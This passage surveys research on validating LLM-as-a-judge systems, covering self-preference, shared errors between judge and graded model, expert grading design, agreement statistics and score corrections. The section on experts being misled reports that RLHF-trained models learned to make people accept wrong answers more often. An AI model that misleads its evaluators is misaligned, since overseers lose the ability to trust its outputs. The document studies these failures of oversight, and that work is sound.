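Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two cases by using questions with known answers. Eleven judges each compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. The team looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases in mathematics and 73% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

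Both results can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Its overall record looks good, and its failures are concentrated in the few cases where it has made a mistake. More capable models also tended to stick to their wrong answers more often than less capable ones. A judge weaker than the system it grades is wrong more often, and the system is right in more of those cases.

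A judge can't favour its own answers when it grades a different model, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of resemblance had to correct for accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their errors are independent.

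Their measure is called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. On a multiple-choice question, each model gives every option a probability. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the results gives the chance that they would pick the same option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Then

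CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa, so 0 again means agreement at chance level.

Two models might each answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence and get 70 right. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for shared right answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 for shared wrong ones, or 0.52. If the models pick the same option on 76 questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

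In this example, one of these models judges the other by accepting every answer that matches its own. The table compares independent errors with shared ones.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| CAPA | 0 | 0.5 |
| Questions with the same right answer | 49 | 60 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 3 | 16 |
| TPR | 70% | 86% |
| TNR | 90% | 47% |
| Score the judge gives | 52% | 76% |

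The evaluated system and the judge are each right 70% of the time in both columns. Only the overlap in their errors differs, and the greater overlap cuts the TNR almost in half and raises the score by 24 points. Real judges do more than compare answers, so the effect on them should be smaller.

Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The judges graded free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing the answer key. The team measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge (CAPA) on multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. The average correlation between a judge's scores and similarity was 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because better models also resemble capable judges more. After the team adjusted for accuracy, correlations between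 0.35 and 0.65 remained.

A judge's errors can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, scored Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

The same team also found that leading models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. If that has continued since early 2025, choosing a judge from another company protects less against shared mistakes than it used to. The MMLU results for different model families in *Cross-Model Disagreement* suggest it may still be worth doing.

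### Judges trained on older models' answers

A further weakness of a trained judge is that it learned from answers that existed when its developers trained it, but it will grade answers from systems released later. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with two groups of models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. The older, weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, while the newer, stronger group solved 42% to 50%.

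The team trained three models as judges, each in three ways, on pairs of answers by the older group. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, and the answer key showed which was correct. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer in both orders of presentation. All nine judges scored 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower on the newer group's answers than on new answers by the older group. Judges trained on the newer group's answers scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on those answers. Their accuracy on the older group's answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

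These losses are much smaller than the falls in TNR described above. One reason may be that these judges compared two answers, so they could use the differences between a correct answer and a wrong one. A judge grading a single answer has no such comparison. Some of the loss may also come from harder questions, because the questions a stronger model gets right only some of the time are harder than those a weaker model gets right only some of the time.

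In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did 2.1 to 10.2 points worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. A team that tests a judge on its training questions will therefore overestimate how well the judge will do in use, even if every answer in the test is new.

Retraining is straightforward in mathematics because the answer key provides labels for the new pairs. For contracts and diagnoses, Singh and colleagues' remedy would require either expert labels or synthetic pairs that have trustworthy labels and pass the training filter.

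### When checking is easier than solving

However, checking an answer can take far less skill than finding it. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,051, but few people could find those factors quickly. Researchers call this verification asymmetry, and Zhou and colleagues give factoring as one example. Another is convex optimisation, a branch of mathematics about finding the best value under constraints. A solution there can come with a certificate, a second calculation which proves that no better value exists.

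In both examples, the answer contains everything a judge needs to check it. Professional work contains only some of what the judge needs. A judge can follow a proof line by line without being able to invent it, but it may not notice a case that the proof leaves out. Similarly, it can read a liability clause and see what the clause covers, but it won't notice a missing exception for fraud unless it knows that the exception belongs there or a rubric tells it to look. The argument from asymmetry is therefore strongest for errors that are visible in the text and weakest for omissions, which strong systems also make.

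There is also direct evidence that judging and solving are partly separate skills. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks covering mathematics, general knowledge and conversation. As is usual, the models that were better solvers were also better judges. They then tested whether a given judge grades an answer more accurately when it can solve the question itself.

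A simple comparison can exaggerate how much a judge's grading depends on whether it can answer the question itself. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89 as a judge on questions it could answer and 33 on questions it couldn't. But the questions a judge can answer tend to be easy, so the evaluated model usually gets them right too. All 11 judges accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, and a judge that does this scores well wherever most answers are right.

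To remove this effect, the team calculated the partial correlation between whether the judge solved the question and whether it graded the answer correctly, holding constant whether the evaluated model's answer was right. This correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5. Lin, Wei and colleagues conclude that judging ability is largely independent of solving ability.

Chen and colleagues report higher correlations between solving and judging, from 0.71 to 0.90, largely because they measured something different. Their correlations are across models, and a more capable model tends to be better at everything. The low figures are across questions within one model. Better solvers can therefore be better judges overall, even if each misgrades many questions that it can solve.

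The figures are also low partly because yes/no data can limit how high a correlation can go. Suppose a judge solves 95% of questions and grades 80% of answers correctly. Even if it misgraded every question it failed to solve, the ordinary correlation between solving a question and grading its answer correctly could not exceed 0.46. Some of these judges solved nearly all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which left very few failures to study.

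The choice of models probably matters most. Lin, Wei and colleagues deliberately used relatively strong judges and relatively weak evaluated models (Ministral 8B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1). Weak models make more errors that a judge can catch without solving the problem, so the judge's ability to solve it should matter less. A stronger system makes fewer of these errors, so the judge has to rely on knowing the right answer.

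An experiment could test this explanation by keeping the judges and questions fixed, as Zhou and colleagues did, and calculating the partial correlation separately for evaluated systems of increasing ability. If the explanation is right, the correlation should be low for weak systems and higher for strong ones. If the correlation stays low even for strong systems, solving ability matters less than the rest of the evidence suggests, and teams could choose judges on their grading record alone.

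Lin, Wei and colleagues also showed that instructions can link a judge's grading more closely to its ability to solve the questions. When they gave each judge its own answer as a reference, the partial correlation between the two skills rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, this improved grading only for judges that solved more than half of the questions. For weaker judges, the reference was wrong too often to help. A prompt that tells a weak judge to solve the problem first can therefore make its grading worse on hard problems.

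### How far the results apply to newer models

All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them from 2024. Qwen2.5-72B had a TNR of 17% when grading Qwen3-32B, but a judge built in late 2026 could do much better or worse when grading a system from the same period. The figures are mainly evidence of how grading changes with the gap between judge and system.

The biggest change since the earlier models is that many judges now reason at length before giving a verdict, which helps. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without this reasoning. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on RewardBench's harder chat questions from 60 to 79. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 45 to 47, still below the 50 expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues found that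 longer reasoning also made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers.

In the only direct test, reasoning at length did not remove judges' difficulty with stronger models' errors. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with two Qwen3 judges that reason this way. Unlike the other judges, these got better at rejecting wrong solutions as problems got easier, but their true negative rate (TNR) still fell when the solutions came from stronger models.

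## Collecting expert grades and measuring agreement with them

Unlike the problems in most of the experiments so far, proofs, contracts and diagnoses have no answer key, so qualified people have to supply the correct verdicts. Their time is expensive, and a team can easily use it to collect grades that are little help in testing whether the judge catches errors.

### Choosing the answers

The answers should come from the strongest system that the judge will face. One judge in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had a TNR 51 points higher on a weak model's solutions than on a strong model's, so testing it only on the weak model would have greatly overstated its TNR on the strong one. If the judge will grade several systems, each needs its own sample.

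The questions should be a random sample of those the system will get in use, and none should come from the judge's training data, because Singh and colleagues found that judges do better on questions they trained on. Grading only one answer per question is also best, because ten answers to the same question often share an error and so provide less evidence than ten answers to different questions.

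The errors in the sample should be ones the system made by itself. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, used an easier design, testing 37 models as judges on 534 items chosen so that about half were bad. The tasks were fairly simple, such as spotting personal information, and many of the answers came from small models. One person labelled everything, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. GPT-4o and several open models matched the labels closely, but that is weak evidence that they would match expert grades on proofs or contracts. Biskupski and Kleber recommend AI judges only for "basic quality and security assessments".

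### What planted errors can show

Planting errors in sound answers is a cheaper alternative to expert grading, because the correct verdict is already known. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from RAND that automates this. In its test for AI agents, one model plans changes to the record of an agent's work, a second makes them, and a third can check that the result now breaks the grading rules. A person then accepts, edits or rejects each item.

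Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that the software had spoiled, mainly because the model making the changes refused to write some of the harmful content. Three of the four judges then gave the right verdict on 14 of the 16 records, and the fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so on 11. A gap of three records is too small to rank the judges, but Claude Opus 4.5's five misses justify examining it more closely before relying on it for this task.

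A judge that misses planted errors is probably unfit for the work, but one that catches them may still miss errors the graded system makes itself. Planted errors often clash with the text around them, whereas a strong system tends to build the rest of its answer on its mistake. Planted errors also include only faults that somebody thought of. They are therefore best used to rule out bad judges before the team pays for experts.

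A team can also test its experts by mixing spoiled answers into the pile they grade. If an expert accepts 6 of 20 spoiled answers, the team knows that this expert misses some errors. The team should leave the spoiled answers out when it calculates the judge's TNR.

### Choosing the experts and keeping them blind

Experts should be qualified to do the task they are grading. A mathematician who works on probability may be a poor grader of a proof in algebraic geometry. Before the main study, the experts should grade a few practice answers separately and then compare their grades, because early disagreements often come from unclear instructions. For example, without clear instructions, one lawyer may reject any clause with a drafting slip, while another rejects only clauses that would fail in court.

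The experts also need the materials that a careful professional would use, such as the case file, and enough time to read them. They shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, what the judge decided, or how their colleagues graded it. An expert who has read the judge's reasons for accepting a proof may be more likely to accept it too, and the study would then overstate how well the judge agrees with experts. Models have recognisable styles, so hiding the model's name isn't always enough. Including answers from several systems and a few written by people makes the source harder to guess.

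At least two experts should grade each answer, with a third to settle disputes. If the experts can only accept or reject an answer, the third needs to see only the answers on which the first two disagree, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The team should keep the original grades as well as the settled ones, since it needs the originals to measure how much the experts disagree.

The team should settle disputes over grades before comparing the grades with the judge's verdicts. If experts review only the answers where they and the judge disagree, every grade they change turns a disagreement into an agreement, so the judge's measured performance can only improve. Any second look should also include a random sample of the answers on which everyone agreed.

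### How expert disagreement limits the result

Even a perfect judge will disagree with experts when they make mistakes. The table assumes that every answer has one correct grade and that experts make mistakes independently.

| How often each expert is right | Two experts agree | Perfect judge agrees with one expert | Perfect judge agrees with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 95% | 99% |
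| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% |

If two experts agree with each other on 82% of answers, a judge that agrees with one of them on 82% may be about as good as they are. The judge's figure is therefore hard to interpret without the experts'. Using the majority grade of three experts raises the highest agreement a judge can reach, though by less than the table suggests if the experts tend to miss the same things.

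The effect on TNR can be much larger when the evaluated system is strong, because the system makes so few errors that even a small rate of wrongful rejection can account for a large share of the expert's rejections. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right, and an expert wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers and catches 90% of the wrong ones. The expert rejects 13.5 answers on average, but 4.5 of those are correct. A perfect judge accepts those 4.5, so its measured TNR is 9 out of 13.5, or 67%. With the majority vote of three such experts, it would be 94%.

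### When more than one grade is defensible

Two lawyers can also disagree because both grades are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a validation study ignores this possibility, which it calls rating indeterminacy. It compares forced choice, where the expert must pick one option, with response sets, where the expert ticks every option that seems reasonable.

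Suppose ten lawyers read a borderline clause, and all of them would tick both "accept" and "reject" if allowed. When they have to choose one, eight accept the clause because they give a draft the benefit of the doubt. The AI judge would also tick both, but it rejects the clause when it has to choose. A forced-choice study would count this as a disagreement with eight of the ten lawyers, even though the judge and all ten view the clause the same way.

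Guerdan and colleagues prove that when experts must pick one option, their picks can't reveal every answer they would have accepted unless there is an option for each possible set of acceptable answers. If the answers are accept and reject, this takes only one more option, "both are defensible". In their simulations, judges chosen with one grade per item and this extra option did as well as judges chosen with three grades per item without it. The raters in these simulations were invented, but the extra option takes almost no effort to try.

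They also re-analysed online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so it was unclear how many of the raters who chose it would also have considered "toxic" a reasonable answer. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed with the raters on whether to allow a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small agreed 6% of the time. If 40% would have, Claude agreed 42% of the time and Mistral 100%. The recorded ratings were the same in both cases, so they could not show which judge was better.

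The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

A team can score a judge against response sets by comparing the share of experts who tick each option with how often the judge ticks it over repeated runs. A simpler method is to count a verdict as correct if enough experts ticked it, but this is lenient because either verdict counts as correct on a borderline answer. For accept/reject verdicts, a team could instead calculate TPR on answers that the experts consider clearly correct and TNR on those they consider clearly wrong, and report the number of borderline answers separately.

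### When experts are misled

Experts can also accept wrong answers because the answers are persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models trained on human approval. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, then compared the verdicts with the known solutions. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

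These figures come from 2024 models and people working under time pressure, so they don't show how often a current system would mislead a specialist with a full day to work. The result is still a reason not to rush experts, especially if the system was trained on human approval.

This kind of mistake can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose a system gives 100 wrong answers. Experts catch 80 of them, and the judge catches 50, including 48 of those the experts caught. The judge's measured TNR is 48 out of 80, or 60%, although its true TNR is 50%. The experts marked the other 20 wrong answers as correct, so the 18 that the judge also accepted are counted as correct judgments.

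### Choosing a measure of agreement

Many studies report only raw agreement, which can look impressive even for a mediocre judge. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, for 21 judges on three benchmarks. The judges ranged from Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the leading models when the team tested them in spring 2026. The table gives the gap between the two measures in percentage points, treating a kappa of 0.50 as 50%.

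| Benchmark | Average gap between raw agreement and kappa | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (people's preferences between chat answers) | 38.6 points | 0.376 | 0.511 |
| JudgeBench (hard questions with a correct answer) | 23.7 points | 0.271 | 0.875 |
| RewardBench (mixed pairs with one answer marked better) | 10.2 points | 0.616 | 0.898 |

On MT-Bench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa ranged from 34 to 41 points. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. The best judge had 84.9% raw agreement, which would give a kappa of 0.77 under their assumption of three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third. They report 0.51, probably because their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa appears to include them.

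The gap on RewardBench is easier to interpret. With two options, each correct half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.80.

The ranking of judges also changed between benchmarks, so a leaderboard of chat preferences would be little help to a team choosing a judge of proofs. The paper's summary gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its full table shows one of 15: Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. MT-Bench scores are so close together that small differences can move a judge several places. Large differences in ability can also barely show in MT-Bench scores. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench.

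JudgeBench is closer to what such a team needs, but GPT-4o wrote the answers that judges grade. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with a kappa of 0.875. Because GPT-4o is much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, this score doesn't show how well Claude would grade a system stronger than itself.

For accept/reject verdicts, TPR and TNR are the most useful figures to report, each with its margin of error. Kappa is useful for comparing how well the judge agrees with the experts to how well the experts agree with each other on the same answers. It is less suitable for comparing results across systems because it can fall when the system improves, even if the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same, as in the earlier example of 100 graded answers.

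### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures has an obvious pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that gives a yes or no answer on whether a judge can replace a human grader. The test needs at least three graders and usually 50 to 100 items. Suppose three lawyers, A, B and C, have each graded the same 100 clauses.

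1. Leave out lawyer A.
2. For each clause, count how many of the other two agree with A, and how many agree with the judge.
3. Find how often the judge matches the others at least as well as A does, and how often A matches them at least as well as the judge does. Say the judge does better on 10 clauses, A does better on 15, and they tie on 75. Ties count for both, so the judge gets 85% and A gets 90%.
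4. Subtract an allowance from A's figure, because human grades cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 20 points for experts, which reduces A's figure to 70%.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's 85% is above 70% by more than chance would explain. Here t is −3.0 and the p-value is about 0.002, so the judge beats A.
6. Repeat the steps for B and C, with a correction for running several tests at once.
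7. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the lawyers, which here means two of the three.

In this example, the judge beats A even though A did better on more of the clauses. A judge that passes is an acceptable substitute for one more grader of the same kind on the same kind of work, given the saving in cost. A team that can't tolerate a loss of quality should use a smaller allowance. In most cases, an allowance of 10 points required 100 to 150 items.

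The test measures agreement with the experts, so passing it doesn't show that the judge is correct. Calderon and colleagues assume that no one knows the true grades and prove that the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. If all three lawyers overlook a missing exception for fraud, a judge that notices it scores lower.

The standard version can also pass a useless judge when the evaluated system is strong. Suppose 90 of the 100 clauses are good and the lawyers grade every one correctly. A judge that accepts everything ties with each lawyer on 90 clauses and loses on 10, so it scores 90%. Each lawyer scores 100%, which the allowance reduces to 80%. With 100 clauses the difference is statistically significant, so the judge beats all three lawyers even though its TNR is zero. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced grades, and a team with a strong system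 should use it or report the TNR alongside the result.

The original trials applied the test to six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench, where the human experts agreed with one another only 66% of the time. Disagreement among graders makes the test harder to pass because it is then less clear who matches the group better. Results also varied within a task. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with questions about shape.

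*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to studies where different experts grade different answers, as often happens when specialists are busy. It repeatedly draws a sample of answers and a few human grades for each, then replaces one of those grades with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement is not meaningfully lower in the mixed groups than in the all-human ones. About 100 items were often enough, and models passed in about half of the cases tested.

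### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Other tests need few or no expert grades because they check whether a judge gives the same verdict when nothing important has changed. The simplest is to run the judge twice on the same answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judges often fail this test. An inconsistent judge can't be right every time, so the test is an easy way to find problems.

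A consistent judge may still be wrong every time. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the judge most affected by the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. Its verdicts were repeatable partly because it kept favouring the same position.

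Norman and colleagues recommend that before using a judge, teams should at a minimum report kappa, swap the order of the answers, repeat each run at least three times, and use at least two different kinds of benchmark. If the judge is highly repeatable, teams should check that it isn't also strongly biased by position. These checks help teams choose which judges to test further, but none of them requires expert grades of the system that the judge will evaluate.

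The Judge Reliability Harness also tests judges by changing an answer's spacing, wording or length without changing its content. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on four benchmarks and found that none was reliable on all four. They conclude that changes in layout reduced reliability more than changes in wording.

The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. When the judges scored student essays from 1 to 6, the average result ranged from 35% to 53% across the three layout tests and was 60% for rewording. But it was only 37.5% for essays repeated unchanged, so layout may not have been the cause of the lower results. On one benchmark of harmful requests, rewording did more damage than layout. Most of these tests used only about ten items, so one item could move a result by about 10 points.

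Repeating a fixed set of answers every month can also reveal changes in the judge. Companies can update the models behind their online services without notice, so a judge may change after the team has validated it. If its verdicts on the fixed set shift, the team may need new expert grades.

### How many answers the experts must grade

The number of answers depends mainly on how precisely the team wants to know the judge's TNR. If the TNR is p and the experts have found n wrong answers, the 95% margin of error is about

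1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The team doesn't know p in advance, so it can assume 0.5, which gives the widest margin. For a margin of 10 points, it needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 96

That is 96 wrong answers. If the system gets 20% of questions wrong, the experts have to grade about 480 randomly chosen answers to find them. The table gives the figures for other error rates and shows how little a sample of 100 answers would reveal.

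| System's error rate | Random answers needed to find 96 wrong ones | Wrong answers in a sample of 100 | Margin on TNR from that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 240 | 40 | ±15 points |
| 20% | 480 | 20 | ±22 points |
| 10% | 960 | 10 | ±31 points |
| 5% | 1,920 | 5 | ±44 points |

The formula is only approximate for the smallest samples, but experts still have to grade more items from a better system to find out whether the judge can catch its errors, because it makes fewer of them. A sample of 100 items is often enough for the alternative annotator test, but it is far too small to measure the TNR of a judge grading a strong system.

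These are averages, and a random sample of 480 will contain fewer than 96 wrong answers about half the time, so the team should plan to grade some extra answers. Measuring TPR needs no extra grading, because the same 480 answers would include about 384 correct ones, enough for a margin of 5 points.

Expert grading can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes five minutes per grade and $500 an hour for medical experts. At that rate, three experts grading 480 answers each would take 120 hours and cost $60,000. If the first two agreed on 82% of the answers and the third graded only the rest, the cost would fall to about $44,000. A long proof could take hours to grade, which would raise the cost accordingly.

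### Choosing which answers to grade

A team can collect fewer expert grades by using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers the experts grade. Suppose the judge accepts 850 of 1,000 answers and rejects 150. Experts then grade 200 of the accepted answers and find 20 wrong, and grade 100 of the rejected answers and find 60 wrong.

Estimating the TNR requires scaling each group up to its full size, because the experts graded two thirds of the rejected answers but less than a quarter of the accepted ones. After scaling, the judge missed 85 wrong answers (10% of the 850 it accepted) and caught 90 (60% of the 150 it rejected), so its TNR is 90 out of 175, or 51%. Combining the groups without scaling would give 75%, since the judge rejected 60 of the 80 wrong answers in the sample, but that figure is too high because the sample underrepresents the judge's misses.

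With 300 grades, the margin of error is about 11 points. A simple random sample would need about 450 for the same precision. The experts must not know which group an answer came from.

To choose answers for experts to grade, Metric Match instead starts by having several other models grade the whole collection and measuring how closely the judge agrees with them. It then draws 20 random subsets of the required size and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement over the whole collection. Experts grade only that subset. The idea is that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models will also be typical of its agreement with people.

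Unell and colleagues tested this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings of stories, summaries and medical texts. On average, the method's estimates of agreement had 18.7% less error than those from random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human grades to reach the same accuracy. In the medical example, it needed 25 grades where random selection needed 50, which saved about $1,042.

The chosen subset gave a better estimate than a random one in only 53.8% of individual trials, so the advantage in any single study is small. The benefit was greatest with five or ten grades and had mostly disappeared by 50, so the method would add little to a study of several hundred answers. Unell and colleagues designed it to estimate correlations between scores, not to find wrong answers.

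The method's central assumption is also least safe when the evaluated system is stronger than all the models involved. If the judge and the other models all accept the same wrong answers, which is more likely given Goel and colleagues' findings, their agreement doesn't reveal the error, and the method has no basis for sending those answers to an expert. Random selection doesn't depend on what the models can detect, so a team should keep at least part of its sample random.

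## Correcting a judge's scores with a small set of expert grades

After a validation study, a team has a few hundred expert grades and can get thousands of verdicts from the judge. The expert grades are too few to give a precise score, and the judge's verdicts are biased. The two main ways to combine them both estimate the score the experts would have given if they had graded every answer, so neither removes the experts' own mistakes.

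### Adjusting for the judge's error rates

Rogan and Gladen proposed the older correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

The answers that a judge accepts are a mixture of correct ones and wrong ones it has missed. If the system's true score is s, then

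accepted share = s × TPR + (1 − s) × (1 − TNR)

Solving this for s gives the correction:

s = (accepted share + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

In the earlier example of 100 graded answers, the judge accepted 74%, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 50%. The corrected score is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%, which is what the experts found.

The raw score can be too high or too low. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, Lee and colleagues calculate that the raw score is too high when the true score is below 75% and too low when it is above. Two systems with true scores of 60% and 90% would get raw scores of 66% and 84%, so a 30-point lead would look like 18 points.

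The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, which is zero if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, and no correction is then possible. If the denominator is close to zero, the formula magnifies every error in the three measured quantities.

### Adding the gap between expert and judge

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no error rates. The team measures the average gap between expert and judge on answers that both have graded, then adds it to the judge's average on a much larger set:

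PPI estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (expert grade − judge's grade) on the doubly graded set

Suppose the judge from the earlier example grades 5,000 more answers by the same system and accepts 76%. On the 100 answers that both the experts and the judge graded, the experts' average was 14 points below the judge's, so the corrected estimate is 76 − 14, or 62%.

A later version, PPI++, starts from the experts' average instead. It adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's averages on the two sets, and the team picks the fraction that gives the most precise result. Here the best fraction is about a half. Of the answers the judge accepts, 73% are correct, compared with 23% of those it rejects, so each extra acceptance raises the expected number of correct answers by about 0.5.

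The table compares the methods on this example. Each moves the experts' 60% by some multiple of the 2-point difference between the judge's averages.

| Method | Multiple of the 2-point difference | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' 100 grades alone | 0 | 60% | ±10 points |
| PPI | 1 | 62% | ±10 points |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 0.5 | 61% | ±9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 2.5 | 65% | ±19 points |

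If the 100 answers are a random sample of the system's work, a 2-point difference is probably due to chance and should count for little. The error-rate correction treats it as evidence that the system did better on the 5,000 answers and enlarges it to 5 points.

Lee and colleagues show that the error-rate correction remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the set graded by both the experts and the judge and the large set graded only by the judge, as long as the judge's true positive and true negative rates are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is biased when the shares differ in this way. But the condition on the judge's rates is hard to meet if, for example, the experts graded harder questions, because Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept fewer correct solutions as problems get harder. If the experts instead grade a random sample of the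 large set, the problem is avoided and PPI is the better choice.

### How much precision the corrections give

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes/no grades and large random samples, tuned PPI is at least as precise as plain PPI, which is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a random 10% of the human votes for the corrections and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits.

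Tuned PPI gave 90% confidence intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for the error-rate correction. An interval 96 points wide covers almost every possible win rate. The intervals from uncorrected scores never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent.

However, each correction used only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the standard formula those votes alone would give an interval at most about 26 points wide. Even the best correction therefore seems to have been no more precise in this test than the votes alone. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with TPR and TNR adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46.

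Lee and colleagues worked out when the error-rate correction beats using the same number of expert grades alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. If TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85%. When both are 90%, the correction helps only if the system's true score is between 17% and 83%, which excludes many strong systems. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chat answers, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

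### The factor-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how much any such correction could save. They measure the saving with the sample efficiency factor, which is how many times more expert grades a team would need, without the judge, for the same precision. If 100 expert grades plus the judge are as precise as 150 expert grades alone, the factor is 1.5. They prove that

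factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grade and the expert's. For yes/no grades it follows from quantities already introduced. With s as the true score and a as the accepted share,

ρ² = (TPR + TNR − 1)² × s(1 − s) / (a(1 − a))

For the judge in the earlier example, ρ² is 0.20 and the limit is 1.25. Running the judge on a million more answers wouldn't raise the limit, because the team still has to learn from the expert-graded answers how the judge's verdicts relate to the truth.

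Their main result applies when the judge is weaker than the system it grades. If raw agreement is at least 0.5 and no higher than the system's true score, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor cannot exceed 2, which means the judge can at best halve the number of expert grades needed.

To see why, suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge agrees with the experts on 90, so each makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers, and its 10 mistakes are all correct answers that it rejects. A rejected answer is then as likely to be right as wrong. The factor in this best case is 1.8, and it approaches 2 only as the system and the judge both approach perfection.

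The proof assumes that grades are yes or no, that the experts grade a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the grades, not the content of the questions. Dorner and colleagues use the condition on agreement to represent a judge that is weaker than the system, and they say it suits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The limit need not apply to a judge that is worse at the task than the system if the judge agrees with the experts more often than the system is right.

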